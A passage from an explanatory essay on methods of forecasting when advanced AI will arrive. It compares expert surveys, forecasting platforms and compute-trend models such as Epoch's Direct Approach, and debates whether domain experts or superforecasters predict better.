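| Repeated panel | The same people's judgements, month after month | Changes in who answers; poor forecasts on short-term questions |
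| Forecasting platform | The judgements of whoever joins, revised at any time | Forecasts that have gone out of date; the weight given to people with poor records |
| Explicit model | Measured trends and assumptions about what AI requires | Any single input that new data contradict |

The platforms' main advantage is speed. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters discussed questions about catastrophic risks, including when advanced AI would arrive. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the organisers rewarded people both for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas on a platform they could have changed their forecasts the day after the release.

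A forecasting platform still has selection bias, because its users choose whether to take part. It also can't score a forecast for 2050 until 2050, so a user's record comes from questions that resolve sooner. The White House council suggested prediction markets, which pay people for being right. Long-range questions are difficult for markets too, since few people will tie up money for 25 years on a bet about AGI.

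Models replace one large judgement with several smaller ones. Suppose human-level AI needs a million times as much effective computing power as developers can use today, and the amount they can use grows fourfold each year. Human-level AI would then arrive in about ten years, because 4¹⁰ is about a million. If the amount only doubles each year, it would take about twenty years. If the requirement is ten times larger, fourfold growth adds less than two years. Anyone can check the growth rate next year and run the calculation again.

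Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built a more detailed model called the Direct Approach. It uses scaling laws, the measured relationships between computing power and AI performance, to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would require. An earlier model by Ajeya Cotra based its estimate on comparisons with biology. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Epoch's default inputs give a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median arrival year of 2036. Those inputs extrapolate past trends, and the result isn't the considered view of Epoch's staff.

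The weak point of such a model is the requirement, which nobody can measure in advance. Muehlhauser noted that estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, and that most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He found it a little interesting that simple hardware projections agreed so closely with expert opinion. But the best-known projections had circulated for years and may have shaped that opinion.

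Forecasters can also combine judgement with modelling. The same piece on the Direct Approach runs the model with the tournament participants' forecasts of some inputs. This applies people's judgement to narrower quantities, some of which they can check within a few years.

### Whether experts are the right people to ask

The main objection to all these surveys is that someone can understand AI very well and still be bad at predicting when it will reach a given level. The best-known evidence for this comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the LEAP paper. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarises the research: subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own area, crowds often beat them, and a few superforecasters consistently beat the crowds.

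According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), superforecasters also change their predictions more often than other people, but in smaller steps. They give more precise probabilities, such as 37% where most people would say 40%, and pay more attention to the scope of a question, such as whether it covers one year or five. The gap between AI researchers' forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" suggests that many of them don't consistently pay attention to scope.

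Defenders of expert surveys can reply that Tetlock's tournaments mostly asked about geopolitical events a few months away, and *AIA Forecaster* warns that skill in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to another. For example, in July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups did badly, but the experts' probability was almost four times as high. One event can't show that experts are better in general, but it does count against simply leaving AI timelines to superforecasters.

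A second reply is that forecasting a technology requires some knowledge of it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered human domain experts the most valid source of estimates, though they thought few people knew both a risk area and AI development well enough. They agreed that some superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain tasks. They also discussed using language models to simulate experts, because real ones are scarce and expensive.

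Muehlhauser's objection applies to superforecasters as well. He cited Carrie Mullins's review of past technology forecasts, which suggested that extrapolating measured trends is usually more accurate than expert judgement. But he gave very little weight to the extrapolations available for human-level AI. Even if extrapolation has a good record on technologies with a clear trend, it can be of little use where nobody knows which trend matters.

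Asking AI experts is reasonable for questions about the next few years, where knowing what laboratories are working on should help. For dates decades away, neither experts nor superforecasters have a track record, so LEAP's practice of asking both is the best available response. So far, the two groups' median dates for AGI are only three years apart. They differ more, relative to the time remaining, on the nearer-term question of when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, while the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028.
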